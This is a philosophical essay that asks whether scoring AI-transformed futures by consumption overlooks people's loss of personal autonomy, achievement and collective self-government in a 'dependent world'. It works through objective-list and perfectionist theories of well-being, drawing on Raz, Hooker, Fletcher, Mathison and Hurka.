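"Control" covers three things that the dependent world affects to different degrees. A person has personal autonomy if she directs her own life, for instance by deciding whom to marry and how to spend her days. She has a causal part in events that happen partly because of what she does, as when a nurse's work helps a patient recover. A group, such as a country or a trade union, has collective self-government if it runs its common affairs, and each member has a share in it.

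A say in government, control over one's own life and influence on the world can each exist without the others. A monk who votes for his abbot helps govern the monastery but follows a timetable he didn't write. An engineer in a dictatorship can change thousands of lives with her bridges but have no say in how the country is governed. A hermit directs his own days but affects almost nothing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes personal autonomy from political autonomy, which is having one's decisions heeded in a political setting. It also lists moral autonomy, the capacity to work out the moral law for oneself, which philosophers usually trace to Kant. The dependent world need not damage moral autonomy, since people can still work out what is right and do it even if no institution needs them.

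| | Experience machine | Experience machine with result machine | Dependent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality | Missing | Missing for the user, though the results are real | Present |
| Personal autonomy | Missing once she is inside | Missing once she is inside | Weakened, but private choices remain |
| Causal part in what happens | Missing | Missing: results match what she would have done, but she does nothing | Mostly missing in the economy and politics, present among family and friends |
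| Collective self-government | Missing | Missing: the machine adds the contribution she would have made | Almost entirely missing |

Results can depend on what a person was like without her doing anything to produce them, as when an executor spends a dead woman's money exactly as she would have spent it. So although the result machine would have produced fewer cures if its user had been a worse scientist, that dependence isn't enough to change the machine's entry for causal part.

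The entry for personal autonomy in the dependent world is more seriously disputed, because philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sets out the range of views. Uma Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult, has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and faces no outright coercion. By that standard, people in the dependent world are as autonomous as anyone. Marina Oshana sets a stricter standard, under which a person must have actual power over matters of elemental importance to her life. In her example, a lord protects a serf but controls the general and routine aspects of his life, so the serf lacks autonomy even if he warmly approves of the arrangement. People in the dependent world are better placed than serfs because they run their own households and can move away,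 but worse placed in one respect, since the lord needed the serf's labour and no one needs theirs.

### Trivial choices and forced choices

People in the dependent world still make private choices, but two imaginary cases from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the philosopher Joseph Raz, suggest that having choices is not enough for autonomy. Polanowska-Sygulska (2025) retells both in *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*, a Polish essay on Raz's moral philosophy.

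Raz describes two people who, he thinks, do not lead autonomous lives. One is a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life. His basic needs are met, but all his choices are trivial and short-term, such as whether to scratch the left side of his nose or the right. The other is a woman hunted by a bloodthirsty beast on a desert island. Her choices matter, because a wrong one would kill her, but she spends all her strength and intelligence on staying alive and can't pursue any other aim.

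Higher consumption would help the hounded woman but not the man in the pit. Many poor people live a mild version of her life, with most of their energy going into food and rent, and growth frees them from it. This is a good reason to treat consumption as a rough guide to autonomy. But the man in the pit already has what he needs, and consuming more wouldn't give him anything to decide.

How far the dependent world resembles the pit depends on which choices matter most. Wall quotes a list of decisions that liberals have long regarded as basic, including political activity, intimate relations, public expression of opinion, choice of associates, membership of self-governing groups such as unions, and choice of occupation. People in the dependent world choose their partners and friends much as we do. They can also vote, join a union or take up carpentry, but the votes and the union change nothing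 and the economy doesn't need the carpentry. Half of the choices on the list still matter, so even at worst the dependent world offers far more room and better company than the pit.

Raz thought that an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. In a passage Penner quotes in *Taking Raz Seriously*, he says that independence shows autonomy to be "in part a social ideal". AI systems that filter what people read could undermine independence even if people's options stayed the same. People may also hand over private decisions voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depend on the user's values, and users who appeared to carry them out word for word. The study shows that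 this happens, but not that it has become normal.

Raz's cases show what autonomy requires, but not that autonomy is good for the person who has it. The man in the pit must be bored and wretched, so a hedonist can explain why his life goes badly without mentioning autonomy, and Wall agrees that it is hard to see how anyone could be satisfied with such a life. Wall's example of a satisfied person without control is therefore a better test, but Wall assumes, without arguing for it, that autonomy is part of well-being.

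Raz tied the value of autonomy to the kind of society people live in. In another passage that Penner quotes, he wrote that people in a society built around autonomy can prosper only by being autonomous. The dependent world might be different, and people who grew up in it might prosper without autonomy. According to a review of *Ethics in the Public Domain* in the London Review of Books, Raz found value even in fairly closed cultures, but thought a way of life is worth much more to someone who freely accepted it when other options were open. The first generation in the dependent world might have freely accepted it, perhaps by voting for it, but their grandchildren would have had no alternative.

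Wall doubts that even the first generation's consent would be enough. He distinguishes a life someone once chose freely from one in which she keeps making her own decisions, and he thinks only the second is autonomous in the sense that matters for well-being. Otherwise we would have to ignore what a person loses after she freely signs her freedom away. He also points out that people build their lives around particular options. A family farmer forced by the market to close his farm may no longer be able to lead the life he chose, even if he is legally free to do anything else. In the move to a dependent world, this loss would fall on people who had already built careers, but not on their grandchildren.

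Raz also held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of something good, so people lose nothing of value when they lose bad options. If so, AI systems could narrow people's choices to worthwhile ones without making anyone worse off, as long as they didn't coerce or manipulate. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a later chapter, concludes that both of Raz's claims are too strong.

### The objection to the score

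The argument against scoring futures by consumption doesn't need the experience machine at all. In its best form it has three premises:

1. How well a person's life goes depends partly on something other than her consumption and survival, namely control.
2. Two futures with equal consumption and survival can differ in how much control people have.
3. In the past, richer people mostly had more control, so consumption was a fair stand-in for it, but advanced AI may break that link.

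A consumption-based score can then rate two futures as equal when one of them is worse for the people in it. A little notation shows what each premise contributes. Suppose that the true value of a year of life is

w = u(c) + k · a

where a is the amount of control a person has and k is what each unit of it adds. The claim that well-being depends on control means that k is above zero. If control has always risen with consumption along a fixed path, then a is itself a function of c, so w depends on c alone. A modeller who ranks futures by consumption will then get the order right without ever mentioning control. Once control can change by itself, two futures with the same c differ in value by

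k · (a₁ − a₂)

and no choice of ū or γ can recover this difference, because c is the same in both.

Almost everyone can accept that well-being depends on more than consumption, including hedonists, since pleasure depends on friends and health as well as money. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, once people have met their basic needs, social relationships predict well-being much better than extra consumption does. But people in the dependent world have relationships, and more time for them. The objection works only if the two worlds differ in the thing that matters to well-being, so evidence about relationships doesn't support it.

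The evidence on work is closer to the case of comfort without control. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews research on people who don't work or don't need to, with AI in mind. After people lose a job against their will, their day-to-day feelings often stay fairly stable, but their life satisfaction and health suffer and more of them die. This fits the idea that control matters, though these people also lose income and standing among neighbours who still work, and neither loss need happen where nobody works. Harm to health and feelings would also matter to a hedonist. The disputed claim that control matters even when people feel just as good without it still rests on reactions to the result machine and to Wall's satisfied person. I find those reactions believable but weak. The objection needs only a k above zero, though, which is a weaker claim than the view in *When Autonomy Breaks*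 (2025) that autonomy is essential to being human. A k above zero leaves open whether the resulting error is large or trivial.

The two imagined worlds are defined to have equal consumption but different degrees of control. In practice, comfort might not last without control. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state that no longer depends on its people might come to see them as threats or inconveniences. If that always happened, hunger and early death would soon lower the dependent world's score, and the score would not need a separate term for control.

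*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* discusses two groups whose lives suggest that comfortable dependence can last. Citizens of the Gulf states have long had well-paid public-sector jobs under governments they have little power to change. The other group is financially dependent spouses, whom the review compares to people who would rely on the state or on centralised AI production. Neither parallel is close. A spouse often gives care that the partner needs, and can usually leave.

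The claim that AI may break the link between wealth and control rests on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Growth used to strengthen people's position by making their labour more valuable, but it would no longer do so if AI did the work. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, also makes the comparison with oil states. According to the paper, a government that drew most of its income from taxing AI capital would lose its reason to look after its citizens.

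Oil states are mixed evidence for the objection. They show that a country can be wealthy without being politically free, but also that consumption was never a very good proxy for control. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so revenue that doesn't depend on labour doesn't always end self-government. The evidence suggests that the link between consumption and control may fail, but falls well short of showing that it will. The possibility is enough for the objection to apply to the score, because an economist who uses the score to compare possible futures has to be able to compare one in which the link holds with one in which it fails.

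### How much control people have now

Many people would reply that they already live in something like the dependent world. One vote among tens of millions almost never decides an election, and hardly anyone has altered the course of a war or a recession. If having a say over large events mattered much to well-being, most of the lives we think of as good would be going badly.

This is largely right about large events, and it narrows the gap between the two worlds, because a citizen of the self-governing world also has only a tiny share in them. Wall notes that nobody has perfect control over their life, and Raz called the question of how much is enough "an enormously difficult problem". If people need only a sufficient level of control, ordinary citizens today and people in the dependent world might both have it. Wall thinks it is a mistake to stop at sufficiency, since people can gain from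 options beyond an adequate set. On that view, a loss of control can matter even for someone who had little.

The reply works less well for the control people have close to home. Most people affect what happens through a job, a family or a neighbourhood, and a nurse or a plumber makes a visible difference every week. In the dependent world, people lose the influence they have through work. But the self-governing world has the same consumption and may well have the same machines. If AI can do all the work there too, nurses and plumbers will be needed only if people decide to keep some work for themselves, which might lower consumption. Only people in the self-governing world can make that decision, and how much the two worlds differ in people's influence over what happens depends on what they choose.

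Voters also have power as a group. Tens of millions of people, each with a negligible share of that power, can remove a government. In the dependent world they can't, so the group has lost something large even though each member's share was tiny. Whether this loss makes the members' own lives worse is a separate question.

### Unjust, or worse for people

Suppose a government removes a man from the electoral roll who has never voted and never would. It wrongs him, but his life goes on as before, and it is hard to say that he is worse off. Losing self-government might wrong nearly everybody in the same way. Wall describes a view of autonomy that would explain why, on which a person's autonomy can bind others without being good for her. For example, a physician must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would clearly serve the patient's interests.

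If the loss of control in the dependent world is only of this kind, a consumption-based score measures well-being correctly. A planner who preferred the dependent world because it was one per cent richer would still be making a mistake about justice. The remedy would be a separate rule against certain futures, and u(c) could stay as it is.

One way to tell the two apart is to remove the wrongdoer. Wall supposes that the man fell into the pit through bad luck, so nobody wronged him, but he still can't lead his life on his own terms. Wall also argues that the value of a person's options depends less than people usually think on whether another person or nature has closed them off. The dependent world can come about in much the same way, since nobody has to seize power in Kulveit and colleagues' account. So we can imagine that every step towards it was lawful, popular and well meant, and ask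 whether people are still worse off.

Losing personal autonomy seems to make a person's life worse, whoever or whatever causes the loss. A woman left with only trivial choices has lost something. The same seems true, though a little less clearly, of a woman who has spent twenty years learning a craft that nobody needs any more. Collective self-government is different, because if a people drifted blamelessly into letting AI systems write their laws, and the laws were good, it would be much harder to point to anyone whose life went worse as a result.

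Raz and the philosopher Avishai Margalit offered a reason to think some lives would. In a 1990 essay quoted by Polanowska-Sygulska, they derive a nation's right to govern itself from the value of belonging to groups that shape much of a person's life. They argue that the prosperity and self-respect of such groups matter a great deal to their members' well-being. A people who lived as the wards of their machines might lose that self-respect, and its members might be worse off as a result. But they could keep their language, religion and customs, and belonging to the group would still be worth a good deal to them. Most of what is wrong with losing collective self-government therefore seems to be injustice, and a smaller part is the well-being people lose as members of the group.

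This limits how large a control discount is justified for the dependent world. Personal autonomy is the kind of control with the strongest claim to be part of well-being, and people there keep much of it. They lose almost all collective self-government, which has the weakest claim.

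## Objective-list theories of well-being

The most direct way to give control a value of its own is to put it on a list of things that are good for people. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) gave theories based on such a list the name "objective-list theories". The goods on the list count whether or not anyone wants them, so a woman who has lost control of her life can be worse off even if she never wanted control and doesn't miss it. But that depends on whether control is on the list, and philosophers disagree about what the list should contain.

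### Which things are good, and why they are

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, separates the question of which things are good for us from why they are good for us. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with divine-command theory, which explains why acts are wrong (God forbids them). An objective list resembles the commandments, while preference-satisfaction theory resembles divine-command theory because it explains why things are good for a person (she wants them) without listing them.

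On this classification, hedonism is also a list theory, with pleasure as the only item on its list. In reply to the objection that pleasure depends on a person's attitudes in a way that other goods don't, Fletcher describes an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him, although he doesn't want it. So hedonists can't complain that list theorists ignore what people want, since hedonists do too.

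A list theorist may explain why the goods on her list are good, as perfectionists do by appealing to human nature, or she may just list them. According to Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, the theory identifies no underlying feature that the goods share. Without an explanation, unfamiliar futures are harder to compare, because the theorist has no general account to apply to new candidates, such as a citizen's share in running her country, and must judge each one separately.

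### Five lists

Parfit offered his goods only as examples of what a list might contain. White, a philosopher of education, quotes them together with Parfit's examples of bad things. John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the natural-law tradition, named seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). James Griffin's list comes from his 1986 book on well-being, and its items are listed in *Well-Being*, a chapter of a later book on bioethics. Hooker's list, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, is the most recent of the five.

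| List | Goods | Autonomy | Achievement | Political self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis (1980) | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | Partly, under practical reasonableness | No | No |
| Parfit (1984) | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty | Not among the goods, but loss of liberty and manipulation are among the bads | Not by name | No |
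| Griffin (1986) | Accomplishment, autonomous living, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fletcher (2013) | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | No | Yes | No |
| Hooker (2015) | Pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy | Yes | Yes | No |

Finnis uses "practical reasonableness" to mean using one's own intelligence to choose how to act and live, which takes some freedom. Fletcher omits autonomy but says he had no room to test it, so he hasn't clearly rejected it. Griffin's later *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’* (1998) gives a shorter list of happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations, followed by "and so on", so it's hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about autonomy.

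Political self-rule appears on none of the lists, probably because they include only things one person can have or do, and self-rule is something a whole people does together. A list theorist could count each citizen's share in self-rule as part of her autonomy, but nobody in the table clearly does.

### Testing an entry

Hooker counts a life as autonomous to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, makes choices that reflect her own value judgements, and has thought about those judgements at least once. He adopts this account without arguing for it. To test whether something belongs on the list, he imagines two lives for the same person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of it, and asks which is better for her. If he judges the life with more to be better, he looks for the best explanation, because the addition might have brought other goods with it.

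In the case of autonomy, the rival explanation is that people who choose for themselves end up with more pleasure, better friends or greater achievements. Hooker answers that they often don't, since people who make their own decisions also miss opportunities, ruin friendships and fail at projects. We can therefore imagine two lives equal in pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge, only one of which is highly autonomous. The highly autonomous life seems better to Hooker. His comparison closely resembles the one between the self-governing world and the dependent world, but its strength depends on the reader's reaction, and Hooker reports only his own.

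He also asks whether we feel sorry for people who lack a proposed good. We feel sorry for people without friends or autonomy, he says, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives, so he tentatively concludes that moral goodness isn't a separate part of well-being. He admits that a lack of sympathy is weaker evidence than sympathy, because something else may be blocking our sympathy, such as a belief that the person deserves what she gets.

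Political self-rule does poorly on this test. Few people feel sorry for a foreign resident merely because she can't vote in the country where she has settled, though she usually chose to move and may have a vote elsewhere. We feel something for people whose whole nation lives under foreign rule, but much of that feeling is probably indignation, which fits the view that losing self-government is mainly an injustice.

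### What survives in the dependent world

Hooker's five goods match Griffin's almost one for one, so a single pass through them covers both lists.

People in the dependent world would still have pleasure, and may well have more of it. Many of their pleasures would be passive, though, and Raz thought that a passive pleasure adds to a person's well-being only if it fits her general direction in life. On his view, an afternoon in the sun does nothing for the well-being of someone with no interest in beaches. Hooker disagrees. He thinks that if a man begins to savour a drink each night before bed, and nothing else in his life changes, he is a little better off. On this view, the comforts of the dependent world do add to well-being, though less than the pleasure of pursuing something worthwhile.

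In the dependent world, people keep their friends and have more time for them. The danger is that they might replace those friends with the AI companions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though nothing in that world forces them to. Fletcher treats affection as part of friendship. If he is right, a person who exchanged her friends for a system that felt nothing for her would lose the good of friendship, however much she enjoyed the conversation.

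The dependent world is good for knowledge in some ways, since anyone who wanted to learn physics would have an excellent tutor. Hooker follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in ranking broad explanatory knowledge above trivia such as old batting averages, and thinks that knowing important facts about oneself matters even more. People in the dependent world can know themselves as well as we know ourselves, but they can't follow the reasoning behind the laws they live under. This is a loss, though most citizens today couldn't explain how their central bank sets interest rates. Fletcher mentions another view, that knowledge may be good for us only because finding something out is an achievement or exercises a virtue. If so, the loss is larger, because an answer from a machine is worth much less than one we worked for.

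Hooker also follows Hurka on achievement, which they rank by how difficult and extended it is. Many achievements survive by that standard. People can still learn the cello or bring up children well, and chess players still play although computers beat them. But people lose the achievements that consist in meeting a need. The bioethics chapter *Well-Being* describes Sanaa, a medical researcher whose vaccine proves effective against a serious childhood disease, but who dies just before the news reaches her. Some people judge that her success made her life better even though she never knew of it. In the dependent world, Sanaa could do equally difficult work on a vaccine for as many years, but it would save nobody because AI systems would already have a better one. The same would happen in the self-governing world unless people there decided to keep some of this work for themselves.

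People have less autonomy because work and politics are no longer important options for them, though marriage, friendship and religion still are. Autonomy also requires that choices reflect a person's own value judgements, and this condition is at risk because AI systems make most of the stories, news and lessons. Hooker says that if Jack controlled Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, she would lack autonomy. If AI systems shaped what people valued to that degree, people would lack autonomy too, however many options they had.

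How bad the dependent world looks varies with the list. It looks worst on Hooker's and Griffin's lists, where achievement and autonomy both suffer. On Fletcher's, achievement suffers, and perhaps self-respect does too, if people are ashamed that nobody needs them. Most of Finnis's goods would remain intact, because people could still play, worship, make friends and look at paintings. Only practical reasonableness would clearly suffer. Someone whose list contained just pleasure, friendship and knowledge would find little wrong and would apply a control discount close to zero. Anyone who uses an objective list to criticise a consumption-based score therefore has to defend particular entries, above all autonomy and achievement.

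### Are the lists arbitrary?

If so much depends on what is on the list, critics can fairly ask why each item belongs there. Fletcher answers that every theory of well-being faces the same question. Explanations stop somewhere, and hedonists have no informative explanation of why pleasure is good for us, just as preference-satisfaction theorists have no informative explanation of why getting what we want is good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that all these theories ultimately rest on reflective judgement.

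This is a good answer to a hedonist who claims that her theory is better justified. But Hooker makes five unexplained claims to her one, so he has more chances of being wrong. The lists also differ, which shows that reflection hasn't led everyone to the same conclusions.

List theorists can narrow their disagreement about what belongs on the list by checking whether one entry is just a form of another. Friendship, for example, might be a kind of achievement. Hooker argues that it isn't, assuming that the more of a good a life has, the less any further amount of it adds. In a life full of achievements but without friends, one more achievement would add little but one friend would add a great deal, so friendship must be a separate good.

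By the same argument, autonomy isn't a kind of achievement either. Suppose a celebrated musician has a manager who has always decided what she plays, where she lives and whom she sees. Being free to run her own life would improve it more than another prize would. A hedonist could still reply that this freedom would improve her life so much because she would enjoy it.

### Goods that leave a person cold

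The philosopher Peter Railton thought it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that what is good for a person might fail to engage him. The bioethics chapter gives the example of Tushar, who has no interest in accomplishment. He picks several worthwhile goals, achieves them and isn't impressed. It's hard to believe that he would be better off accomplishing a lot more if it made him somewhat less happy. Many people in the dependent world might feel the same about running their own affairs.

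Fletcher answers that every good on his list involves some positive attitude on the person's part, so a person cannot have one of these goods and be wholly indifferent to it. For example, nobody can have a friend without caring about him, or achieve something without aiming at it. Fletcher can therefore accept what is attractive in Railton's remark without agreeing that things are good for us because we want them.

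Fletcher's defence is harder to apply to autonomy. Hooker's autonomous person makes choices that reflect her values, so she cares about what she chooses, but she need not care about having the choice. Suppose a woman would be just as happy if somebody else picked her career. If having a wide range of options is still good for her, it is good without engaging her, so Fletcher's defence doesn't cover it.

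Richard Arneson, another defender of objective lists, rejects Railton's requirement and holds that something can be good for a person even if she doesn't endorse it. Hooker supports the same position with the example of a woman who resents a relationship for years and then comes to see it as a blessing, perhaps the only significant good in her life. If she is right, she was better off all along, even when she would have denied it, and this would have been true even if she had died without changing her mind.

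Hooker's example is persuasive, but the woman later comes to approve of the relationship, and that may be what convinces us it was good for her. The example gives much less support to the claim that autonomy benefits a person who would never care about it, however long she lived and however much she learned.

Railton requires only that a person would find the good attractive if he were rational and aware. People in the dependent world who don't want control could therefore still be losing something, provided they would want it once they understood what they lacked. Some philosophers hold a stricter, hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit only people who actually enjoy or want them. On that theory, the control discount would apply only to people who cared about control.

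### Paternalism and contented people

Some people suspect that a list of what is good for everyone gives officials an excuse to run other people's lives. Fletcher replies that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may force it on you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point and notes that John Stuart Mill, on some readings, combined an elitist view of well-being with a strict ban on interference. If autonomy is on the list, forcing another good on someone also takes a good away from them.

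The political philosopher Will Kymlicka goes further, claiming that people gain nothing from worthwhile activities they are forced to pursue, because a life goes better only if the person leads it by her own values. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, thinks this is too strong. A patient treated without his consent loses the value of choosing for himself but still gains from the treatment. The dependent world would be far worse on Kymlicka's view than on Mathison's. If AI systems steered people into worthwhile lives that they didn't value, Kymlicka's view implies that they would gain nothing, while Mathison's implies that they would gain a good deal and lose some autonomy.

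The suspicion is harder to answer when people say they are content. Suppose nine in ten people in the dependent world tell a survey that their lives are going well and that they don't want power back. A list theorist who includes autonomy has to say they are overlooking a loss. She can point out that contentment sometimes misleads. A political prisoner who has given up hope and stopped wanting freedom would still seem to benefit from getting it back. But that comparison helps only a little, because people who grew up in comfort haven't been worn down as the prisoner has.

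Telling contented people that they are missing something doesn't force anything on them, but a planner who adds a control discount to her score would give up some of their consumption for control they might not ask for. A planner who leaves the discount out also decides for them, by assuming that control is worth nothing. Perhaps the best reason to include the discount is that people in the self-governing world can still hand over control later, whereas people in the dependent world can't take it back.

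### How much the other goods weigh against pleasure

Even if autonomy and achievement belong on the list, losing part of them may cost a little or a lot. Fletcher leaves open how important his goods are relative to one another. A simple way to combine them is to add them up:

w = p + k₁·f(g₁) + k₂·f(g₂) + …

Here w is how good a year of life is, p is the value of its pleasure, each g is the amount of some other good, and each k is that good's weight. The function f turns an amount of a good into value. If Hooker is right that each extra unit of a good adds less value the more of it a life already has, f rises steeply at first and then flattens.

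Suppose f is the square root and full autonomy is 100 units. Falling from 100 units to 64 lowers f from 10 to 8, while falling from 36 units to none lowers it from 6 to 0. Losing 36 units therefore lowers f three times as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top. People in the dependent world lose autonomy from the top, so their loss of well-being may be modest even if autonomy has a large weight. Losing their remaining private choices would be much worse. The same reasoning applies to achievement.

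Other ways of combining the goods give harsher results. Fletcher mentions the possibility that some goods are necessary for a good life, so that no amount of pleasure could make up for having too little of them. If autonomy were one of these, people in the dependent world could not have good lives if their autonomy fell below the minimum. Hooker wonders whether any amount of passive pleasure, such as Ajay's bedtime drink, is worth choosing over a significant amount of the other goods. If none is, a planner should never accept a serious loss of control in exchange for extra comforts of that kind.

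Weijers's survey about Boris is some evidence against these extreme views, since about half of the respondents thought enough pleasure could make up for losing touch with reality. However, they weren't choosing between pleasure and control.

How a life feels seems largely to settle whether it is worth living, while other goods, such as friendship and achievement, make more difference to how good it is beyond that. A person in constant agony has a bad life even if she has loyal friends and great achievements. Someone who is blissful in the experience machine doesn't seem to have a bad life, only one that is much less good than it could have been.

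### Harm or missing good

Losing autonomy could also be bad in itself, as pain is. Mathison imagines a terrible back pain stopping him on his way to buy an ice cream. He misses the pleasure of the ice cream and also suffers the pain, so the missed pleasure is only part of what is bad about his afternoon.

With pleasure and pain there is a neutral state in between, in which a person feels neither. Autonomy has no such obvious midpoint, because losing autonomy is the same thing as coming under outside control. There is one scale, from full autonomy to none, and the question is where on it the value passes zero. Mathison sets out three possibilities, which differ only in where the zero falls. To see what they imply, suppose that everything else in a person's life adds up to 60:

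| Lack of autonomy is | Value of full autonomy | Value of no autonomy | Whole life with full autonomy | Whole life with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a missing good | 100 | 0 | 160 | 60 |
| partly a harm | 50 | −50 | 110 | 10 |
| only a harm | 0 | −100 | 60 | −40 |

The difference between the two lives is 100 in every row, so a planner who only has to rank them can ignore the question. It matters if extinction is a possible outcome, because Jones's model sets death at zero. In the bottom row, a life with no autonomy scores below zero, which makes it worse than death.

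The control discount is 63% in the top row, 91% in the middle row and 167% in the bottom row. If a lack of autonomy is only the absence of a good, the discount can't exceed 100% as long as the rest of the life is worth living.

Mathison looks for cases that would show what level of autonomy is neither good nor bad for a person. In one, John's parents force him to become a philosopher, and he is as happy as if he had chosen it himself. The Epsilons in *Brave New World* and the hero of *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme, are happy but have almost no autonomy. Mathison judges that their lives are still worth living. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because their happiness could be outweighing a real harm from the lack of autonomy. Addiction and cults are also poor tests because they bring suffering. When he tries to imagine a life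 with nothing good or bad in it except some amount of autonomy, he has no clear reaction.

Mathison concludes that a complete lack of autonomy is neutral for well-being. He suggests it looks worse because indoctrinating somebody is a serious wrong, and we easily mistake that wrong for an additional harm. An addict and a victim of manipulation may have lost the same amount of control and be equally badly off as a result, although only the victim of manipulation was wronged. Mathison admits that he has no reply to someone who thinks the lack of autonomy is a mild harm.

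Parfit's examples point the other way, since he counted manipulation and the loss of liberty among the things that are bad for people. Hurka's view of knowledge does too. Mathison reports that Hurka thinks false beliefs about one's own place in the world are positively bad, and worse than the corresponding true beliefs are good. On this view, people in the dependent world who wrongly believed that their votes still counted would be harmed by that belief, and learning the truth would remove the harm.

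The answer may also differ from person to person. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) describes three violinists who play at a party and never notice whether anyone is listening. Newbie would be thrilled to have an audience but doesn't expect one. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate to be without one. Paycheck only wants her money. Pallies judges that having no listeners is very bad for Diva and makes little or no difference to the other two. Having everybody listen is very good for Newbie and makes little difference to Diva or Paycheck.

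Pallies describes only how attitudes affect well-being, and he leaves room for things that are good or bad regardless of attitude. Still, his cases suggest that the move to a dependent world would harm the people who lived through it. They took control for granted, as Diva takes her audience for granted, and many would hate to lose it. Some of their grandchildren might be like Newbie and lack something good, while others might be like Paycheck and lose nothing, unless autonomy is good for people however they feel about it.

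A comfortable life in the dependent world would be worse than no life only if lacking autonomy were a harm that outweighed a lifetime of pleasure, friendship and knowledge. The people there still choose their partners, friends and pastimes, so they have far more autonomy than the Epsilons, whose lives seem worth living to Mathison. List theorists can consistently hold that the dependent world is much worse than the self-governing one, but almost all of them should still prefer it to extinction.

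## Perfectionism and the exercise of human capacities

Perfectionists trace every human good to the exercise of capacities central to human nature. They can therefore judge how people fare in an unfamiliar future, such as the dependent world, by working out which of these capacities people still use there and how well they use them.

### From Aristotle to Hurka

Perfectionism goes back to Aristotle's function argument, which holds that the good of any kind of thing depends on its characteristic activity. The characteristic human activity is reasoning, so a human life goes well when the person reasons well, which for Aristotle means living by the virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to confuse what makes somebody a good human being with what is good for her. A critic can agree that a good human being would be virtuous and still think that pleasure, power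 or honour would be better for her.

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka tried to strip the theory of doctrines earlier writers had attached to it, and kept the claim that people's good lies in developing what is essential to them. He takes this to be their physical nature and two forms of rationality. Theoretical rationality is the capacity to form beliefs, and practical rationality is the capacity to form intentions and carry them out.

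Hurka updated his account three decades later in a series of lectures at Oxford. He treats knowledge and achievement as mirror images (Hurka 2024). When someone knows something, her mind matches the world because of her evidence and not by luck. When she achieves something, the world comes to match her mind because she acted competently. Hurka's golf shots always land on some precise spot, occasionally near the hole, but he doesn't call that an achievement because he lacks the skill to aim for that spot.

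People in the dependent world can keep fit and study whatever they like, so any loss should fall mainly on practical rationality.

### Aims that reach far and organise others

A perfectionist has to explain why curing a disease is worth so much more than tying a shoelace, when a person can do both competently. Hurka compares achievements by the extent of the goal, meaning how many times, places and people it covers, and by how many further goals the person achieves as means to it. He grounds both measures in rational powers that other animals lack.

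He illustrates the second measure with a simplified model. Each achieved goal has one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal that the person achieved as a means to it. Suppose a woman wants a law against dumping waste in her local river, and needs a report on the water and a local campaign to get it. She has to learn some chemistry and collect samples for the report, and recruit her neighbours and raise money for the campaign. If the law passes because of her efforts, the four smallest goals are worth one unit each, the report and the campaign three each, and the law seven. The total is 17, whereas achieving seven unconnected goals would be worth 7.

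In the model, the law counts for half if she pursues it competently but doesn't get it. If she neither pursues it competently nor gets it, the law counts for nothing, but the smaller goals keep their value.

| What happens to the law | Law | Report and campaign | Four smallest goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passes because of her | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| She pursues it competently and fails | 3.5 | 6 | 4 | 13.5 |
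| Nothing she does could bring it about, and she knows it | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In the dependent world, AI systems write the laws and protest changes nothing. Someone who understands this can't pursue a new law competently, because competence in Hurka's sense includes a justified belief that she will succeed. She loses 7 of her 17 units, or 41%. Hurka attaches no importance to the particular numbers, so the percentage is only illustrative.

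She can also get back to 17 units by giving up on the law and building a sailing boat, which takes six smaller goals arranged in the same way. On this measure, people lose nothing when AI systems pursue all the important aims, as long as people can find other aims that are just as intricate.

Extent is harder to replace. Hurka thinks it may explain why Aristotle and other classical philosophers took political life as the model of an active life, since political leaders pursue goals that include a great many people. Nobody does this in the dependent world. Few people have ever led a country, but Hurka also sees extra value in joint activity, where a person intends her own part as a contribution to what a larger group is doing, as campaigners, party members and conscientious voters do. Perfectionism can therefore count the loss of collective self-government as a loss of well-being, but only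 for people who took part. None of the five lists clearly counted it as one.

This loss is probably modest. Hurka says the value of extent has to level off, and he isn't certain how much weight it deserves. Some extended aims also remain possible in the dependent world. A person there can plan her life as a whole, and because Hurka counts every means she uses over the years, an aim she keeps for decades is worth more than a string of new ones. She can also take up a tradition from earlier generations and pass it on.

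In the last of the lectures, Hurka (2024) considers Thomas Nagel's view that with some goods we care only that somebody has achieved them, so one proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enough for the whole species. Hurka allows this as an optional addition to the main perfectionist concern, that everyone should lead a good life. If AI systems made every discovery, people could still learn the proofs, but humanity would not have found them. That might make the future worse without making it worse for anyone in particular, so it adds nothing to the control discount.

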